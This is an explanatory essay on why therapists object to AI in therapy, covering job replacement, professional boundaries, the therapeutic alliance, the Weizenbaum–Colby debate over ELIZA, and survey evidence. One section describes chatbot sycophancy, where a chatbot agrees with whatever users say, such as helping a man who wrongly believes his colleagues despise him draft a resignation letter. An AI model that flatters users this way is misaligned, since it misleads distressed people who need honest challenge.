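# Therapists' objections to AI in therapy: job replacement, boundaries and the human-AI relationship

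## Therapy, its boundaries and the AI tools in question

Psychotherapy, or talking therapy, is the treatment of mental distress through structured conversation with a trained professional. A client typically meets a therapist once a week for a little under an hour to work on a problem such as depression, panic attacks or grief. Programs that imitate part of this exchange date back to ELIZA in the 1960s, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought them into everyday use. Therapists now use such software to write notes and worksheets. Clients and people who have never seen a therapist use it too, and some tell it things they would once have told a professional or nobody.

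Many therapists object to AI in therapy because they fear that it will take their jobs, that it breaks the professional boundaries that keep therapy safe, and that no machine can form the relationship with a client that makes therapy work.

### Who therapists are and who pays them

Therapists come from several professions with different training. Psychiatrists are physicians and can prescribe medication. Clinical and counselling psychologists in the United States typically hold a doctorate, while counsellors, marriage and family therapists and clinical social workers usually enter with a master's degree. The US National Center for Health Workforce Analysis, in *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (2025), counted roughly 104,000 psychologists with doctorates, 154,000 mental health counsellors, 31,000 marriage and family therapists and 52,000 psychiatrists. It also counted 531,000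 social workers, a figure that includes those working in child welfare agencies and schools. In Massachusetts, clinicians with master's degrees provided over 70% of the psychotherapy visits that commercial insurers covered in 2023, according to the Massachusetts Health Policy Commission's *Examination of Payments for Behavioral Health Care Services* (2026).

In America, the states license therapists. Every state requires clinical and counselling psychologists to hold a licence, normally after a period of supervised practice, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Britain's rules are looser. The Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) regulates psychologists, and its *Understanding the regulation of psychologists* lists nine legally protected titles, including "clinical psychologist". But anyone may call themselves a counsellor, psychotherapist or therapist. Many who do so join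 a professional body such as the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), whose members risk losing their registration if they break its code.

Insurers, governments and clients all pay for therapy. *Differences in Self-Payment Versus Insurance Payment for Psychiatric Services* (Wagner Gutierrez, Gertner and Newton, 2025) found that American clients paid for about 15 to 20% of visits themselves between 2012 and 2022, and that by 2020 such a visit cost more than $150 on average. Over a quarter of independent psychotherapy providers in Massachusetts take no insurance at all. The National Center for Health Workforce Analysis reports that providers who stay out of insurance plans mainly blame low rates and paperwork.

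In England, the National Health Service (NHS) offers talking therapies for free, but people who choose a private therapist pay the fee themselves (Rethink Mental Illness, *Are NHS talking therapies free?*). The NHS service uses "stepped care", which NHS England (2025) describes as offering the least intrusive suitable treatment first. Someone with mild depression may start with low-intensity treatment from a psychological wellbeing practitioner and move up to high-intensity therapy if that fails. When an insurer or a health service pays for therapy, it also has a say in which treatment the client receives.

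### The relationship that therapists defend

Researchers call the working relationship between therapist and client the therapeutic alliance. The most common definition, from the psychologist Edward Bordin, has three parts: agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on the tasks that should lead to them, and a personal bond. For a client whose panic attacks keep her indoors, the goal might be to shop alone by spring, and the tasks might be a series of walks, each a little longer than the last. The bond is the trust in her therapist that helps her attempt the first walk.

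Clients with a stronger alliance tend to do better. *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes* cites a meta-analysis of 295 studies that found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome. Bordin's wording could also apply to machines. As *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* points out, he placed the alliance between a person seeking change and a "change agent". Researchers have since used alliance questionnaires with people who have only a phone app. Therapists who object to AI because of the relationship are mostly talking about the bond.

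Therapists' objections repeatedly draw on two older ideas, transference and countertransference. Transference is a client's habit of bringing feelings and expectations from earlier relationships to the therapist, as when a man with a harsh father hears criticism in a neutral question. Countertransference is the therapist's own emotional response to the client, which some schools of therapy treat as information about what is going on between them. According to *A balancing act*, a study of interpreters in therapy with refugees, the idea of the therapeutic alliance grew out of Freud's account of transference and later moved toward a collaboration grounded in the present.

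An alliance can also rupture, meaning that it deteriorates momentarily. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* attributes ruptures to a failure to work together on goals and tasks or to strain in the bond. The client may withdraw, giving short answers and changing the subject, or may confront the therapist and complain that the sessions are useless. Therapist and client repair the rupture by recognising the strain, exploring it and resolving it. In *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024) argue that repair can itself bring about change, but they do not recommend it for every client, and their scheme for deciding who needs it has not yet been tested.

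### Boundaries: a message at eleven at night

Boundaries are the agreed limits that keep therapy professional. *The concept of boundaries in clinical practice* (Gutheil and Gabbard, 1993) lists role, time, place, money, gifts, self-disclosure and physical contact among the areas boundaries cover. They also cover confidentiality and contact between sessions. Most limits call for judgement, though some are absolute, such as the ban on sex with clients.

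Suppose a client who comes on Tuesdays has a bad argument on Friday and wants to text her therapist at eleven that night. *Ethical Issues in Providing Online Psychotherapeutic Interventions*, an early article on therapy by email, argued that a client who writes while a problem is still live can evoke the therapist's presence when it helps. She would not have to reconstruct the argument four days later. But she may become unable to manage without a therapist who is always reachable. *Professional Boundaries and Ethical Obligations in Saudi Arabia*, a 2026 framework, warns of this dependency and recommends that therapists set the channel, a response time (such as 24 to 48 hours on working days) and a separate route for emergencies.

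British guidance lets therapists decide, within limits, whether to have contact with clients between sessions. Millward (2024), in *What do counsellors and psychotherapists mean by boundaries?*, a BACP information sheet for clients, advises therapists to keep contact to arranged appointments as far as possible. BACP's *Boundaries within the counselling professions* (2023) allows messages between sessions, free or for a fee, if the therapist and client discuss them, the arrangement is realistic and the contact is recorded in the client's notes. In the literature, a boundary crossing is a departure from the usual rule that may do no harm, such as replying once between sessions to a client whose mother has just died, whereas a boundary violation harms or exploits the client. Millward also writes that too little flexibility can make a therapist seem unhelpful and cold.

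If the client types the same message into a chatbot, it replies within seconds and keeps replying for as long as she types. Nobody agreed on this contact in advance. It does not enter her notes, and her therapist will hear of it only if she brings it up on Tuesday. No licensed professional is responsible for the advice she gets. These are the concerns behind the boundary objection. The reply is that she may have had nobody else to ask at eleven on a Friday night.

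### The tools, sorted by role

A rule-based chatbot uses fixed rules to select from replies or templates that developers have already written, so a clinician can in principle read every reply before any client does. Most earlier mental health tools worked this way and offered structured guidance, as Kuang, Pope and Zhang note in *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy* (2026). Generative AI composes new text, speech or images in response to ordinary language. It can therefore discuss subjects that no developer foresaw, but nobody has checked what it says before it reaches the client. Developers can also restrict a generative system or combine it with fixed scripts, so products can fall anywhere between the two types.

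Therapists' objections, though, depend at least as much on the role a tool takes as on how it works.

| Tool | What it does | Who controls it | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | Records or listens to a session and drafts the clinical note | The therapist edits the note; the vendor's system processes the recording | The therapist's own note-writing |
| Drafting and planning aid | Produces worksheets, letters or wording for a treatment plan | The therapist, who writes the request and checks the result | Preparation time, and sometimes a colleague's suggestions |
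| Simulated client | Plays a client so that a trainee can practise | The trainer or trainee | Role play with classmates or actors |
| Triage system | Questions people who seek help and sorts them by need or urgency | The clinic, insurer or health service that runs it | Some or all of a first assessment by staff |
| Between-session assistant | Guides exercises, journaling or reflection between appointments | The client, with the therapist's guidance if the therapist knows of it | Paper homework, a diary or a message to the therapist |
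| Digital twin | Talks to clients as an avatar in the name and manner of their own therapist | The therapist who lends the likeness, and the company that operates it | The therapist's own presence, outside sessions or in place of them |
| Stand-alone chatbot | Converses with a user who may have no therapist | The company that operates it, and the user | A therapist, a friend or no help at all |

One product can fill several of these roles. Kuang and colleagues interviewed a therapist who used ChatGPT to translate a breathing exercise into Spanish for a client, and others who used generative AI to invent clients for training. On a client's phone, the same program can be a between-session assistant or a stand-alone chatbot. A therapist can therefore consistently accept AI for her own work and reject it on a client's phone.

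Scribes, drafting aids and simulated clients do supporting work, meaning the notes, planning and training around therapy. Digital twins and stand-alone chatbots can enter direct therapeutic work, which is the conversation with the client and the clinical judgements made in it. Triage is harder to place because it resembles administration but involves a clinical judgement about who needs urgent help, and a wrong answer can leave a suicidal person on a waiting list. Supporting work can also raise boundary problems. For example, a scribe that doesn't affect the conversation may still send a recording of it to an outside company.

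### Cannot, should not, will

"AI will never replace therapists" can mean at least three things. It can mean that AI *cannot* do the work, which is a claim about ability. It can mean that AI *should not* do the work, an ethical claim that could be true even if the software were excellent. Or it can be a forecast that AI *will not* displace therapists from paid work, which depends on what employers, insurers and clients buy.

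A therapist can have a low opinion of AI therapy and still fear that it will replace her. Suppose a counsellor believes that no program can form a bond with a client, and that people in distress deserve one. Her clinic depends on payments from an insurer, which then offers its members a chatbot at a small fraction of the price of a session and stops paying for the first six sessions with a human. Some members are worse off, and others never learn what they missed. The clinic loses its income and she loses her job, though everything she believed about chatbots is still true. Economists would call this substitution, meaning that AI does work a therapist would otherwise have been paid to do, whether or not it does it equally well. Her low opinion of the software may even add to her fear, since she expects clients to get something worse.

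In a stepped-care system like England's, a health service could also put a chatbot on the lowest step and displace wellbeing practitioners without anyone claiming that it matches a psychotherapist. Conversely, a therapist may think AI quite capable and still expect to keep a full caseload, because 40% of Americans live in areas that the government designates as short of mental health professionals.

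The objection about job replacement is essentially a prediction, while the objection about boundaries is mostly a claim about what should happen. The relationship objection starts from the claim that AI cannot care about a client. Even if that is true, AI might still help, since a program without feelings could relieve a user's depression. But a chatbot that relieves depression in a trial may still be the wrong thing to offer a frightened client in place of a person.

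### What the evidence can show

Theoretical arguments can show what follows from a definition of therapy, but not whether the definition is right. Surveys count opinions and habits, mostly in convenience samples of people who were easy to find or chose to answer. Even when many therapists make the same prediction about jobs, it is still only a prediction. Interviews bring out reasoning that tick-box answers leave out. Kuang and colleagues interviewed 18 American therapists, which is enough to show a range of views but far too few to estimate what percentage of therapists hold each one.

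Written comments show what people raise unprompted, but they overrepresent those who feel strongly. In *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026), 354 of 766 survey respondents wrote substantive comments. Their median age was 51, compared with 44 for the rest. In the survey's structured questions, the same sample also reported uses of AI that the comments rarely mentioned, such as treatment planning.

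A report from practice can show that something happened once, but it can seldom show how often it happens or whether the AI caused it. Controlled experiments are better at isolating causes, but their results apply only to the program, clients and number of weeks studied. Layoffs, contracts and strikes are the most direct evidence on jobs, although employers rarely act for a single reason. Codes and laws govern what therapists may do. Under BACP's *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026*, in force since 1 November 2026, members remain responsible for any decision they make on the advice of an AI tool. That rule is not evidence of how often such tools make mistakes.

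## Can a machine be a therapist? The arguments

The dispute over machine therapists began in 1966. In January, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published an account of ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. In February, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues proposed using computers to treat patients. Weizenbaum and Colby had worked together but became enemies, and their quarrel already included most of the arguments that therapists now make about ChatGPT.

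### Weizenbaum against Colby

ELIZA needed only simple rules to keep a conversation going. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program scans each sentence for a keyword, splits the sentence using a template attached to that word, and builds a reply from the pieces. For example, one template looks for "you" followed later by "me", and splits "It seems that you hate me" into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The program drops the first part and puts the third into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the same with any other verb in place of "hate". When the program finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

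Weizenbaum called a set of such rules a script. His best-known script made ELIZA respond roughly like a follower of Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who put the relationship at the centre of therapy. *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving*, a later study that used ELIZA, lists Rogers's three core conditions for change as congruence (the therapist is genuine), empathy and unconditional positive regard (she accepts the client whatever he tells her). ELIZA had none of these, but it could imitate a Rogerian's habit of reflecting the client's words back.

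Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem ignorant without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking and credits him with knowledge and insight, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Weizenbaum did not plan to treat anyone, and according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), he meant the program as a platform for research into how people and machines interpret and misinterpret each other.

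People confided in ELIZA anyway. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could be alone with it. At Stanford, where Colby had his own version called Doctor, the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov typed that he was tired of being away from home. The program asked about his family, and he told it his private worries about his wife and children while others watched. McCorduck, who was in the room, took this as a connection between two minds (*The Promise of the Doctor Program*, 2020). Weizenbaum took such episodes as a warning. In 1976 he wrote that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*).

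Colby saw computer therapy as a remedy for the shortage of therapists. Patients in American state hospitals might see a therapist once a month if they were lucky, and he argued that a program available at any time would be better, whatever its faults. In *A computer method of psychotherapy* (1966), Colby, Watt and Gilbert estimated that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. They also reassured their colleagues about their jobs, writing that the human therapist would help to design and run the system and "would become a much more efficient man" (quoted in an article on the magazine site Magzter).

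Weizenbaum answered at length in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had thought it essential that a helper "participate in the other's experience" of a problem and come to understand it through empathy. He was shocked that a practising psychiatrist would let "pure technique" replace this. He thought the proposal revealed more about Colby's idea of psychiatry than about computers. Knud Fjeldsted later copied Weizenbaum's words about "pure technique" into the Danish manual for a microcomputer version of ELIZA.

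Weizenbaum's deeper objection applied even if the treatment worked. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had reviewed the book harshly and could not see what was wrong with machine therapy if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lost in exchange. He feared that therapy by computer would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and that this view of people would spread through the culture. He argued that machines *should not* do this work but left open how much of it they could do, and he repeated in the same reply that he could see no limit to how intelligent a computer might become.

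Colby answered that nobody was available to listen to these patients, and asked whether they should therefore be left in anguish. He also responded to the charge of dehumanisation in 1967, arguing that herding thousands of people into hospitals already dehumanised them. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg attacked the cultural fear in *Weizenbaum book* (1976), a review he sent to the New York Times. He observed that the most savage tyrannies in history, Nazism included, had never doubted that human beings possess some unique vital spark, but had thought that their own people had more of it. The philosopher James Moor argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that people should judge which decisions computers may make partly by studying how well they make them.

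Moor's demand of Weizenbaum is fair, because whether patients come to see themselves as objects after talking to a computer is a question about patients, and Weizenbaum supported his answer with an analogy to surgeons, who he thought often end up seeing everyone as something to cut and sew. But evidence that a program relieved depression would not have refuted him, because he was worried about a different effect. Meanwhile, therapists kept experimenting, and in 1987 *The Inhuman Computer / the Too-Human Psychotherapist* described at least twenty years of such work, "with reported success".

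### Empathy and the one who feels it

The most familiar argument against machine therapists is that therapy depends on empathy, which requires feeling, and a program feels nothing. Spero made this argument in 1978 in *Thoughts on computerized psychotherapy*, which granted that computers might match some of the mind's intellectual skills but held that empathy and sympathy were beyond them. The argument is still common. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of 101 articles, found that 29 of them raised empathy or the lack of a human presence.

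In *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, the psychologists Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024) give a more careful version of this argument. They divide empathy into three kinds. Cognitive empathy is recognising what another person feels, emotional empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is caring about the person enough to want to help. They expect AI to equal or surpass people at cognitive empathy, but deny that current AI has the other two. They also argue that people ration empathy because their attention is scarce and empathy is tiring, so a client who receives it learns that she matters to someone. She can't learn this from a chatbot, which would respond with the same warmth to any user.

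A therapist's attention is also for sale, which complicates the argument from cost. The client pays for the hour, but Rubin and colleagues think she values the therapist's willingness to be affected by what she says, which her fee does not buy.

The best reply is that health care usually has a less demanding standard for empathy. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a 2026 plan for a review of the research, notes that health care mostly defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. A program can plausibly do both, and in written exchanges people have sometimes rated AI as more empathic than clinicians. A therapist seeing her seventh client of the day may feel very little and still ask the right question, and nobody checks what she feels. The understanding does not have to be complete, either. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*,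 Weizenbaum (1967) held that absolute understanding is impossible for humans and machines alike, and that how much is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation.

Clients do seem to care who or what writes the replies, however. Rubin and colleagues cite studies in which people found replies less authentic and less trustworthy when they knew or merely believed that AI had helped write them. If the belief alone has this effect, the client may be helped by believing that somebody feels for her, whether or not anybody does. A chatbot would then seem to have to either deceive its users or help them less. *Beyond humanism*, a 2024 paper on relationships with chatbots, rejects this dilemma. Most companion and mental health chatbots advertise that they are artificial, and people who know this form relationships with them anyway.

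How much the argument matters also depends on what the client came for. Rubin and colleagues place clients on two scales, for how much they want practical tools and how much they want human connection. Someone who wants to learn a breathing exercise loses little if software teaches it, but someone who calls a crisis line may lose a great deal, since the main reason people call is to have someone to talk to. Clients can also be wrong about what they need, and may ask for techniques when they are lonely.

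### Bodies in a room

Therapists who object that software has no body usually make two claims. One is that the body carries signals between two people, as when therapist and client read each other's posture, tone and silences. The other is that having a body gives a therapist knowledge she could not get otherwise. She knows what fear is like, for example, partly because her own heart has raced. If therapy works partly through these signals and this knowledge, software cannot do all of it.

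The first claim is the weaker one, because much therapy already happens without the therapist and client in the same room. In internet-based treatment, some therapists and clients only exchange written messages, hours apart. Rubin and colleagues report that the alliance seems to be related to outcome there in much the same way as in face-to-face work. Blease and colleagues note that newer AI systems process images and sound as well as text, so they can register some nonverbal communication. The ethics review also cites Uusitalo and colleagues, who suggest that AI might miss a hard-to-pinpoint "x-factor" that clinicians detect in patients. They concede that not every clinician is good at detecting it.

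Weizenbaum relied on the second claim. He thought that some human knowledge, such as the knowledge in a comforting touch, "involves having a hand to say the very least", as Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes him. He wrote that people learn other things only because other human beings have treated them as human. Lederberg dismissed most of the book's case as repeated assertions of faith, but he agreed that compassion and judgement need a lifetime's experience of being human.

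One objection to this argument is that therapists regularly help people through things they have never experienced themselves. A childless man can treat a new mother's depression by drawing on his training and on what earlier clients have told him. A defender of the argument would answer that he has at least been exhausted and afraid. Comparing telephone therapy with in-person therapy cannot settle the matter, because the therapist has a human body in both cases.

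### Someone who could leave

Some therapists argue that working through transference and repairing a rupture both require a second person with something at stake. A client who expects people to abandon her can learn otherwise from a therapist who could leave but stays, and a client who loses his temper can learn that a relationship survives anger if the therapist could have been hurt by it. On this view, clients cannot learn either from a chatbot, because it cannot be hurt or choose to leave.

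In KevinMD's essay *Artificial intelligence in mental health care shows how lonely we really are* (2023), a clinician describes patients who spent months afraid of what their therapist thought of them, and slowly found the courage to say dark things they had not dared to contemplate. The clinician believes that taking this risk with another mind is itself the growth, and that an AI provider removes the risk. Fiske and colleagues, whom the ethics review cites, argue that clients would be vulnerable with conversational AI because it cannot deal with the feelings they transfer to it.

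Clients can transfer feelings to a program. In Weizenbaum's 1966 sample conversation, a user who has been complaining about her boyfriend tells ELIZA that it is like her father in some ways, and ELIZA asks what resemblance she sees, as a psychoanalyst might. A few lines later she tells ELIZA that it is afraid of her, and then that her father is afraid of everybody. Transference comes from the client, so it does not require a partner with feelings, and a better program than ELIZA could point out the pattern to her. It could also take her through the steps of a repair by detecting that she has gone quiet, asking why and changing course. Developers can even write a chatbot that refuses requests or ends conversations, but they cannot easily give it anything to lose by staying.

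Some people talk more freely because nothing is at stake. McCorduck recalls a finding that patients felt judged by doctors in a way they did not by computers, and could be more candid with the machine. A client might therefore tell a chatbot something she cannot yet tell her therapist. But if the KevinMD essay is right, she would still need to tell her therapist for the disclosure to change her.

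The argument is strongest for people who have trouble with relationships. It is weaker for someone who wants to get over a fear of spiders and doesn't obviously need a therapist who might leave.

### "You don't argue with me"

ELIZA turned its users' statements into questions. Sixty years later, therapists complain that chatbots agree with whatever users tell them. Therapy sometimes requires contradicting the client, so a system that agrees too readily cannot do all of a therapist's job. If a man is convinced that his colleagues despise him and wants to resign, a therapist would ask what they had actually said to him, while an agreeable chatbot might help him write his resignation letter.

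AI researchers call this tendency sycophancy. It can arise because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. Rogers's unconditional positive regard, which is easy to confuse with sycophancy, requires therapists to accept the person but does not require them to endorse all of his beliefs. The therapist can accept that the man is miserable at work and still doubt that everyone hates him.

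This argument applies only to programs that agree too readily, and developers can build programs that do not. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches clients to test their own thoughts and change their habits, uses many questions that even a simple rule-based program can ask. It can ask every user for evidence against a gloomy belief, even if the user gets annoyed. Incentives are harder to fix, because a company that depends on subscriptions may not want to annoy its users. A therapist in private practice has a similar reason to keep clients happy, but her supervisor and professional code may encourage her to challenge them anyway.

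### Who answers for a mistake

A therapist who misses the signs that a client is suicidal may lose her licence, be sued, and have to face the client's family. None of this can happen to a program, so if a therapist must be able to answer for the treatment she gives, a program cannot be a therapist.

*Why care resists coding*, a 2026 article on medical AI, distinguishes AI that assists a clinician from AI that filters the contact between clinician and patient, and from AI that replaces some of the clinician's work with the patient. Its objections are mainly to replacement. AI that assists may be acceptable as long as a human remains accountable and does the interpreting. Weizenbaum had raised the same worry about triage. In 1976, he thought it was technically feasible for a computer to interview people applying to a psychiatric clinic and write up their profiles, but he asked whether it was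 appropriate to give a machine that task.

The reply is that whoever conducts the therapy need not be the one responsible for it. A hospital is responsible for its infusion pumps, and a law could similarly make a company responsible for its chatbot or require a clinician to supervise it. If so, the argument shows only that somebody must be responsible for the treatment, not that a person must conduct it.

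Supervision can become a formality, though. A clinician who oversees several hundred conversations an hour, as in Colby's proposal, could be responsible for all of them without reading any. A therapist who gives a client bad advice can explain her thinking to the client and apologise. A company can pay compensation, but it took no part in the conversation and cannot explain the thinking behind the advice.

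### What the alliance can prove

Therapists often support these arguments with research on the therapeutic alliance. They reason that if the alliance predicts how well clients do, then therapy needs a human therapist to form one. They usually cite *The alliance in adult psychotherapy* (2018), by Christoph Flückiger and colleagues, which reports a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome.

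Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. 0.28 × 0.28 is about 0.08, so roughly 8% of the variation in how well clients do is associated with variation in the alliance. The other 92% is associated with other things, such as how ill the clients were at the start, what happened in their lives during treatment, and measurement error.

That understates the alliance's importance. Suppose that half of all clients improve and half have a strong alliance. A correlation of 0.28 would then mean that 64% of clients with a strong alliance improved, compared with 36% of the others. Most therapists would welcome a technique that made that much difference.

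But the alliance may not be what causes the improvement. Clients may warm to their therapists once they start to feel better, and people who trust others easily may both form stronger alliances and recover faster. Even if the alliance does help, the correlation cannot show that it must be with a human, because the studies of face-to-face therapy compare better and worse relationships with human therapists and never compare a human with a machine.

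Bordin's definition does not settle the question either, because a program can help a client set goals and choose tasks, and only the bond is in doubt. Rubin and colleagues cite a study in which users rated their alliance with a therapeutic chatbot about as highly as other clients rate theirs with therapists. A high score on the same questionnaire may mean something different, though, when the client is rating an app. Rubin and colleagues also describe an internet treatment in which clients had both a program and a therapist. The clients' relationship with the program predicted how far their symptoms fell, while their relationship with the therapist predicted whether they stuck with the treatment. They conclude that people may form a relationship with a digital program, but that it brings different benefits.

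Self-help books are a more direct test of whether a human is necessary. A book cannot feel, be hurt or notice that its reader is crying. If someone works through one alone and stops having panic attacks, recovery does not always require a therapist. Internet-delivered CBT is a similar but more structured test. It turns the lessons and exercises of a course of therapy into online modules that a client can complete with or without a therapist's help.

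The counterexample has limits. People who finish a self-help book may be less ill or more determined than those who give up. Human support also seems to help. Rubin and colleagues report that clients in internet treatments generally improved more and dropped out less when a therapist supported them, though the findings are not conclusive. *Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems*, a 2019 review, noted that few people kept using earlier digital therapies without continued human support. Therapists may help partly just by asking whether clients did the exercises.

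A defender of human therapy can reply that recovering with a book is not therapy. This makes it true by definition that only humans are therapists, but the claim then matters little to a person with panic attacks or to an insurer choosing what to pay for. Martin (2026), in *"Can AI Replace My Therapist?" Is the Wrong Question*, suggests using the arrival of AI to reconsider what counts as good psychological help.

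### Assumption or fact

Charlotte Blease, the health researcher at Uppsala University who led the survey with written comments, thinks that therapists claim to know more than they do. She and her colleagues call the idea that a human presence is irreplaceable "a professional assumption rather than a settled empirical fact". They cite a British study in which one in three adults had used generative AI for emotional support, and two in three of those users reported some benefit. They also cite decades of research suggesting that anonymity can help people open up. They think the complaint that AI offers only a "pseudorelationship" may be beside the point, because people take to chatbots for being able to talk to them in ordinary language and care little about what is replying. They also say therapists ignore that the alternative for many people is no therapy at all.

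This last point is Colby's, and it is still the strongest on his side. The figures on use are weaker evidence, because they show that many people like talking to chatbots, and people can like something that does them little good. Weizenbaum challenged those who took popularity as proof by asking whether it really helps people in an "overly machine-like world" to prefer therapy from machines. Still, Blease and colleagues are right that those who call human therapists irreplaceable need to show it. *Why care resists coding* tries to do so by defining care as an embodied practice "grounded in mutual vulnerability". Current AI cannot care for a patient under that definition, but the definition cannot show that patients do worse without such care. The KevinMD essay draws on patients who got better with a human therapist, but nobody knows how they would have done with a program.

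### What better technology would change

Better technology would most weaken the arguments that AI agrees too readily and that it misses bodily signals. Engineers can work on both faults, by training a model to disagree when it should or by enabling it to detect a shaking voice. A therapist who relies on either argument could find that it no longer applies to the next model.

No improvement in what a chatbot says would refute the argument from empathy, because the argument is about whether anyone means the words. It would fail only if a machine could feel, and there is no agreed test for that. Even if the argument remains sound, it may stop influencing clients' choices if they no longer care whether anyone feels for them.

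The demand for a therapist who can be hurt is odder, because a developer would have to build a program that can suffer and then have it talk to distressed strangers all day. Few of the therapists who make this argument would want that, so it works better as a reason to keep human therapists for certain clients than as a challenge to engineers.

Deciding who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes is a job more for lawmakers than for programmers. Even if a chatbot made half as many mistakes, someone would still have to answer for the rest, and a legislature could decide at any time who that should be.

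Weizenbaum meant his objection to hold however far computing advanced, because "respect, understanding, and love are not technical problems". But he was arguing about what machines should do, and we can't predict from that what people will buy. In *Will Computers Replace Psychotherapists?*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances predicted "with great sadness" that computers would replace therapists, "not at once and not all therapists, but probably most therapists".

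## Surveys: how many therapists expect to be replaced

Surveys have found few therapists who share Frances's certainty. In a German study published in 2025, almost none of the psychotherapists who took part thought AI could ever replace a psychotherapist. Yet in the same year, 38% of American psychologists reported worrying about job replacement, up from 27% a year earlier. Both results can be right, because therapists who doubt that AI can do their job may still worry about losing it.

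### Before ChatGPT

*Artificial intelligence and the future of psychiatry* (Doraiswamy, Blease and Bodner, 2020) surveyed 791 psychiatrists in 22 countries on whether AI would at some point fully replace people in particular tasks. *Machine Learning in Clinical Psychology and Psychotherapy Education* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2021) reports that 75% expected this for documenting and updating clinical records, and 54% for synthesising information to make a diagnosis. *Investigating psychotherapists' attitudes towards artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Wagner and Schwind, 2025) summarises the survey as showing that psychiatrists generally did not expect AI to replace human clinicians in most critical functions.

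Losing a task is different from losing a job, but one can lead to the other. Suppose four psychiatrists at a clinic each spend a quarter of the week on records, and software takes over that work. The clinic could use the time to see more patients, or it could manage with three psychiatrists. We can't tell from the survey answers which outcome the respondents expected.

Blease, who had worked on the psychiatrists' survey, then surveyed students. From April to June 2020, she and her colleagues invited all 120 students on a two-year master's course in clinical psychology at the University of Basel to complete an online questionnaire. Only 37 (31%) completed it, and 27 of them intended to enter a mental health profession. They described in their own words how AI "might change the job of clinical psychologists and psychotherapists" over the next 25 years, and answered three similar questions about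 patients, benefits and harms. There was no tick-box question about replacement. The students' comments totalled 544 words.

Most expected AI to help therapists, for example by running standardised tests, taking over paperwork or giving patients home exercises. Several thought therapists would always be needed because therapy depends on the relationship. One wrote, "I do not believe that machines will replace us". Others expected the job to stay much the same. Only one student saw much good in a machine's relationship with a patient, pointing out that a virtual therapist is less likely to have a bad day or to dislike a patient.

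Another student predicted that chatbots would treat "minor issues", such as a stressful phase of life, and leave the bigger problems to people. This might reassure future psychotherapists, but not the wellbeing practitioners who treat milder problems in stepped-care services like England's.

The sample was 37 students at one university, so it cannot show how common any of these opinions was. The students were also predicting as far ahead as 2045, and ChatGPT was released less than three years after they gave their opinions.

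### One "yes" among 172

Wagner and Schwind asked practising therapists about being replaced by AI. They emailed a survey to 2,607 working addresses from the directory of a German professional association, the Deutsche Psychotherapeuten Vereinigung. Over six weeks, 181 licensed psychotherapists (about 7%) completed it. After excluding two, they analysed the responses of the other 179, who had been in practice for an average of almost 21 years. More than half were 55 or older, and only five were under 35.

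The therapists rated twelve possible uses of AI on a scale from 1 (a weakness) to 6 (a strength). Empathic support for patients scored lowest, with an average of 1.77, followed by feedback on interpersonal problems at 2.35 and treatment by chatbot at 2.67. Only two uses scored above the midpoint of 3.5: virtual reality for practising difficult situations (4.19) and analysing patient information for a diagnosis (3.97). Like the psychiatrists in 2020, these therapists were more willing to use AI for diagnosis than for the relationship with patients. The empathy score measures their opinion of AI, not how well AI conveys understanding.

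Wagner and Schwind also asked whether AI could eventually replace a human psychotherapist. Therapists could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and those who chose "yes" then estimated how long it would take, from under five years to more than 50. Wagner and Schwind reported a statistical test but not how many therapists chose each answer. They excluded the nine who were uncertain, and for the remaining 172 they reported a chi-square of .092 and a p-value of 1.

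A reader can work back from these numbers to the answers. The chi-square statistic measures how far an observed count lies from an expected one:

χ² = (O − E)² / E + (O − E)² / (N − E)

N is the number of therapists (172), O is the number who said "yes", and E is the number expected to say "yes". Wagner and Schwind calculated E using a probability of automation from Frey and Osborne, whose estimates of how easily computers could take over different occupations predate ChatGPT. Wagner and Schwind give this probability as .004. If it was .0043 before rounding, E is 172 × .0043, or about 0.74.

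| Therapists who said "yes" | χ² if the probability is .0043 | χ² if it is exactly .004 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.743 | 0.691 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.142 |
| 2 | 2.157 | 2.512 |

One "yes" and a probability of .0043 reproduce the published figure. The p-value of 1 also points to one "yes", because an exact test of this kind gives that value only when no possible result is closer to the expected number, and the whole number closest to 0.74 is one. Wagner and Schwind do not report the count, so the single "yes" is still a reconstruction. It would mean that 171 therapists said "no". With the nine who were uncertain, the total is 181, so the test seems to have included the two people dropped from the rest of the analysis.

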